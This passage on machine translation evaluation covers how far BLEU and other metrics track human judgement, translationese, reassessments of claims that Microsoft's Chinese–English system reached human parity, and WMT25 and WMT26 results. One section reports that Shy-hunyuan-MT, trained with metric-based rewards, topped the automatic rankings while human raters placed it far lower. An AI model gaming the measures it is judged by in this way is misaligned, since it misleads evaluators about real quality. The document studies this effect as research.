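Under these assumptions, a gain of 0.2 is almost worthless as evidence, because it raises the chance that the idea helps at all only from 50% to 63%. A gain of 0.5 raises it to 79%, which may justify trying the idea if that takes little effort. A gain of 1.0 raises it to 95%, but a replicator should expect a gain of only about half a point.

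The estimate for a two-point gain is too low. It is based on the assumption that true gains of that size are almost impossible, although attention and the Transformer both achieved them. If true gains had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.4, the estimate would be 1.7. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a two-point gain with either standard deviation. A sceptical reader should check whether the baseline was badly trained or the two scores came from different scoring scripts.

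Better experiments make small gains more believable. With three runs of each system and three test sets of 3,000 sentences, the standard error falls to 0.24. A reported gain of 0.5 is then barely statistically significant, and the best estimate of the true gain rises from 0.24 to 0.37.

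## Does a gain in score that survives mean better translations?

A gain in score can survive every replication even if the translations are no better. Replication reduces the role of luck but doesn't correct the metric's errors. If a change raises the BLEU score without improving anything readers value, it will probably raise the score in the next laboratory too. In data from WMT's 2019 competition, only about half of BLEU differences of one to two points corresponded to an improvement that human raters could confirm. A more recent analysis suggests that a difference of about three points is needed for reasonable confidence in an improvement.

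### Bad systems and high correlations

WMT checks metrics by comparing their scores with human ratings. In 2019, raters scored translations from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the meaning, and WMT averaged the ratings for each system. It then calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and each metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means the systems lie on a rising straight line when the two are plotted against each other, and 0 means no linear relationship. BLEU's correlations were generally above 0.8, which looked like strong support for using it.

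Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that one or two very bad systems can produce most of the correlation between BLEU and human ratings. Suppose four good systems have BLEU scores of 30, 30, 32 and 32, and human ratings of 70, 72, 70 and 72, so that the correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system with a BLEU score of 10 and a rating of 40 raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU is still useless for choosing among the first four.

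To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues calculated a value z from each system's average human rating s:

z = (s − median) ÷ (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They removed systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. The table shows the correlations before and after they removed two outliers from each language pair. The metric chrF compares sequences of characters in the translation and the reference. YiSi-1 compares their meanings using a language model's word vectors, and YiSi-2 does the same with the source sentence instead of the reference.

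| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

With all the English–German systems included, BLEU seems to track human ratings almost as well as YiSi-1, and YiSi-2 seems nearly as good as either. Without the two outliers, YiSi-2 has no relationship with human ratings. These BLEU scores come from SacreBLEU. With another implementation of BLEU in the same WMT data, the English–German correlation without outliers was only 0.42, so the choice of implementation can also change how trustworthy BLEU appears.

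WMT's 2019 analysis had suggested that metrics fail on the best systems, because their correlations with human ratings often fell towards zero or below when only the top four systems were included. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in any small group of similar systems. From German into English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, so high quality itself is probably not the cause. Chance can decide the correlation when systems are this close in quality, as a paper's baseline and new system usually are.

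### How often people confirm a BLEU difference

Mathur and colleagues therefore also compared 1,362 pairs of systems to check whether a difference in BLEU came with a statistically significant difference in human ratings.

- When the BLEU difference was not significant, raters still found one system better in half of the pairs.
- When it was significant but below three points, raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs.
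- When it was between three and five points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter.

This makes BLEU a poor basis for deciding which papers to publish. The threshold would have to be above five points to exclude changes that people can't detect, but accepting all the good ideas would require a threshold so low that some accepted differences would fail the bootstrap test. Mathur and colleagues found the same pattern when they included only neural systems built by researchers.

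A gain that appears in both BLEU and chrF is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be, because automatic metrics often make the same mistakes. The study compared five metrics, and more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all five.

Some of the disagreement arises because human ratings are noisy too. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated the power of WMT's usual test on human ratings. With about 1,500 translations, the test has an 81% chance of detecting a difference if the better system's translation gets the higher score 53% of the time. If it does so only 52% of the time, the chance falls to 47%. So some BLEU gains that raters failed to confirm were probably real but small.

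The pairs also mostly compared unrelated systems from different teams. A baseline and a modified version of it are more alike, so BLEU's biases may cancel out better between them. But some changes alter style more than quality, and then BLEU can be misleading even for closely related systems. For example, the non-autoregressive models tied with ordinary ones on BLEU but got lower human ratings.

### Text first written in the target language

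The test set can affect which system looks better, because about half the input in WMT's older news tests had been translated from the target language. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original text, so it should be easier to translate back. Graham and colleagues tested this with WMT data from 2015 to 2018.

As expected, 31 of 32 English–German systems got higher human ratings on input that had originally been German, by an average of 6.5 points out of 100. On such input, however, 62 of 63 English–German systems had lower BLEU scores, by an average of 6.3 points. From German into English, all 50 systems had higher BLEU scores on input that had originally been English, by an average of 10.0 points. The size of these BLEU differences is hard to interpret because the two halves contain different sentences, but the differences show that an absolute BLEU score is weak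 evidence of quality.

For a published gain, it matters more whether both halves of the test set rank systems in the same order. Judging by rank correlations, BLEU ordered about 78% of system pairs the same way on both halves in the 2017 English–German competition, and about 79% in 2018. Human ratings did so for about 89% and 93%. In the worst case, Turkish–English in 2018, the figures were 60% for BLEU and 70% for human ratings. Chance explains some of these reversals, because scores from half a test set are noisier than scores from the whole.

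Some methods, such as back-translation, have an advantage on input that is itself a translation. A team that replicates a gain on newstest2014 will reproduce any such advantage. Graham and colleagues recommend leaving translated input out of test sets.

### Three reassessments of human parity

The most famous case is the Chinese–English system that Microsoft presented in 2018 as equal to professional translators. Its developers had bilingual crowd workers rate isolated sentences from 0 to 100 and found no significant difference between the machine's translations and a human's. Graham and colleagues later split the published ratings by the language in which each sentence was first written.

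| Original language | Distinct sentences rated | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The machine was ahead only on Chinese text that had been translated from English. The table also shows that few sentences supported the claim. The developers reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but many were repeated ratings of the same translations.

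Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had already suspected that the original language of the text mattered. They asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank three translations of each sentence, one each from a human, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. The evaluators saw sentences from 49 news articles in their original order, each with the sentences before and after it.

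On originally Chinese text, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's. On originally English text, Microsoft's ranked slightly but not significantly higher. On the Chinese text, the human translation led by 1.05 on the study's ranking scale when professionals judged it, but by a nonsignificant 0.38 when the researchers did. The professionals also agreed with each other more often. Google Translate ranked far lower in every comparison, so Microsoft's system was clearly better than Google's, even though its parity with human translation was not clear.

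*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) isolated the effect of context. It used only articles originally written in Chinese and only professional translators as judges. They chose between a human and a machine translation of either a single sentence or a whole article. One group saw the Chinese text and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better. Another group saw only the English and judged which translation read better.

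| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except the top one. So even professionals judging original Chinese text could miss the machine's errors of meaning when they saw one sentence at a time. In an article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable in isolation. BLEU doesn't check for such inconsistencies either, because it matches words only within sentences.

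Graham and colleagues criticised both reassessments. Each used few evaluators, who often disagreed, and Läubli and colleagues had only 55 documents. A test with 55 items has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference like the one between the human translation and one of Microsoft's systems, while about 385 items give the usual 80% chance. This is a serious objection to treating a tie as evidence of equal quality. It matters less for the finding that people preferred the human translation, because Läubli and colleagues did get a significant result, though a study this small may have exaggerated the effect.

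Graham and colleagues ran a larger evaluation in which crowd workers rated about 900 distinct sentences per system in their document context. All the text was originally Chinese. The human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. When the same workers rated whole documents, the scores were 78.9 and 76.0, but with just over 100 documents the difference was not significant, so this result alone could have led to another claim of human parity.

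### Metrics against people in 2025

Since 2021, researchers have often judged metrics by pairwise accuracy, which Tom Kocmi and others proposed that year:

accuracy = pairs that the metric and people put in the same order ÷ all pairs

Pairwise accuracy suits the way papers use metrics, and one terrible system can't dominate it the way it can dominate a Pearson correlation. But pairwise accuracy includes easy pairs, so a metric's accuracy on two similar systems is likely to be lower than its average.

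Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated it for 14 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They also estimated how large a difference in metric score between two systems has to be before it is usually statistically significant. For each metric, they fitted a curve that never falls, relating the size of the difference to the chance of a significant result. The last two columns give the differences at which that chance reaches 80%, one for the metric's own bootstrap test and the other for human ratings.

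| Metric | Same order as people | Significant by the metric's own test | Significant in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 84.9% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| YiSi-1 | 79.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0078 |
| chrF | 78.3% | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| BLEU | 76.7% | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| MetricX-25 | 70.5% | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| COMET-22 | 70.1% | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 51.5% | 0.0046 | 0.048 |

A one-point BLEU gain will usually pass a significance test on these data, but it takes a gain of three points to be 80% confident that human raters would also find a significant difference. For COMET-22, the score difference needed to predict a significant difference in human ratings is about four times the one needed to pass a significance test. These thresholds come from pooled data on 14 language pairs, so they could be too high or too low for any one pair. Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of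 a significance test or human evaluation.

BLEU surprisingly did better than COMET-22, which was trained on human ratings. One reason is that several teams had trained their systems to score well on metrics like COMET-22. Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison without those systems, using a form of pairwise accuracy that also accounts for how certain each ranking is. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769, so BLEU had led mainly because those systems lowered COMET-22's accuracy. The test texts were also harder and longer than in earlier years and covered more languages, which may have made trained metrics less accurate.

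BLEU depends heavily on a good reference. On the same refined measure, it scored 0.151 lower in language pairs where annotators ranked the human reference low than in pairs where they ranked it first. COMET-22 scored only 0.043 lower, and several language models that judged translations without a reference did better in the pairs with poor references.

### When automatic and human rankings part

WMT's organisers no longer use BLEU to decide which systems receive human evaluation. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues combined five measures for most language pairs: the trained metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi, and two language models used as judges. Human annotators then marked errors in the translations as minor or major and, for most language pairs, gave each passage a score from 0 to 100.

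A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a version of xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards, and these are much like the measures used in the ranking. The table shows its rank in the human evaluation for five pairs where it had come first automatically, counting the human translation as one of the entries.

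| English into | Human score | Human rank | Best other machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 of 19 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2 of 20 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 of 19 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 of 19 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 of 19 | 77.0 |

The Arabic result is extreme, probably because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that aren't given the target language can easily fail to detect this. The system did well elsewhere, and in ten language pairs it was in the top group among models of up to 20 billion parameters. Its automatic scores greatly exaggerated its lead, although training on a metric had not made it a bad translator.

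Exact human ranks are uncertain too. When several annotators scored the same passages, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. But the largest differences between human and automatic ranks are too big for annotator noise to explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was in the top human-ranked group in 14 of 16 language pairs but came first in the automatic ranking only for Bhojpuri. Bhojpuri was one of two languages for which the organisers' automatic scoring used only a character-based comparison with the reference translation.

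In these results, the human reference was in the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. From English into Chinese, it scored 82.1, while ten machine systems scored between 83.4 and 88.4. This is a problem for BLEU because it measures resemblance to the reference, so a system that already translates better than the reference can lose points by improving further. When systems were much worse than human translators, moving closer to the reference usually meant getting better. It was therefore reasonable to treat a higher BLEU score as an improvement for many of the networks behind the gains on newstest2014, but it is much less reasonable for today's language models.

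### References made by machines

For its 2026 competition, WMT announced that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and checked. A BLEU score against such a text partly measures how closely one machine's output resembles another's. The organisers again planned to judge metrics by their agreement with people, this time using "contrastive" ratings, which compare systems' translations directly. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting data contains 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, counting a set of automatically built references as one system.

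Language models acting as judges may also favour machine-like text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that gave human-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited versions may simply have been more polished, or the judge may have preferred wording close to the source. The judge's developers note that only human ratings can separate the two explanations.
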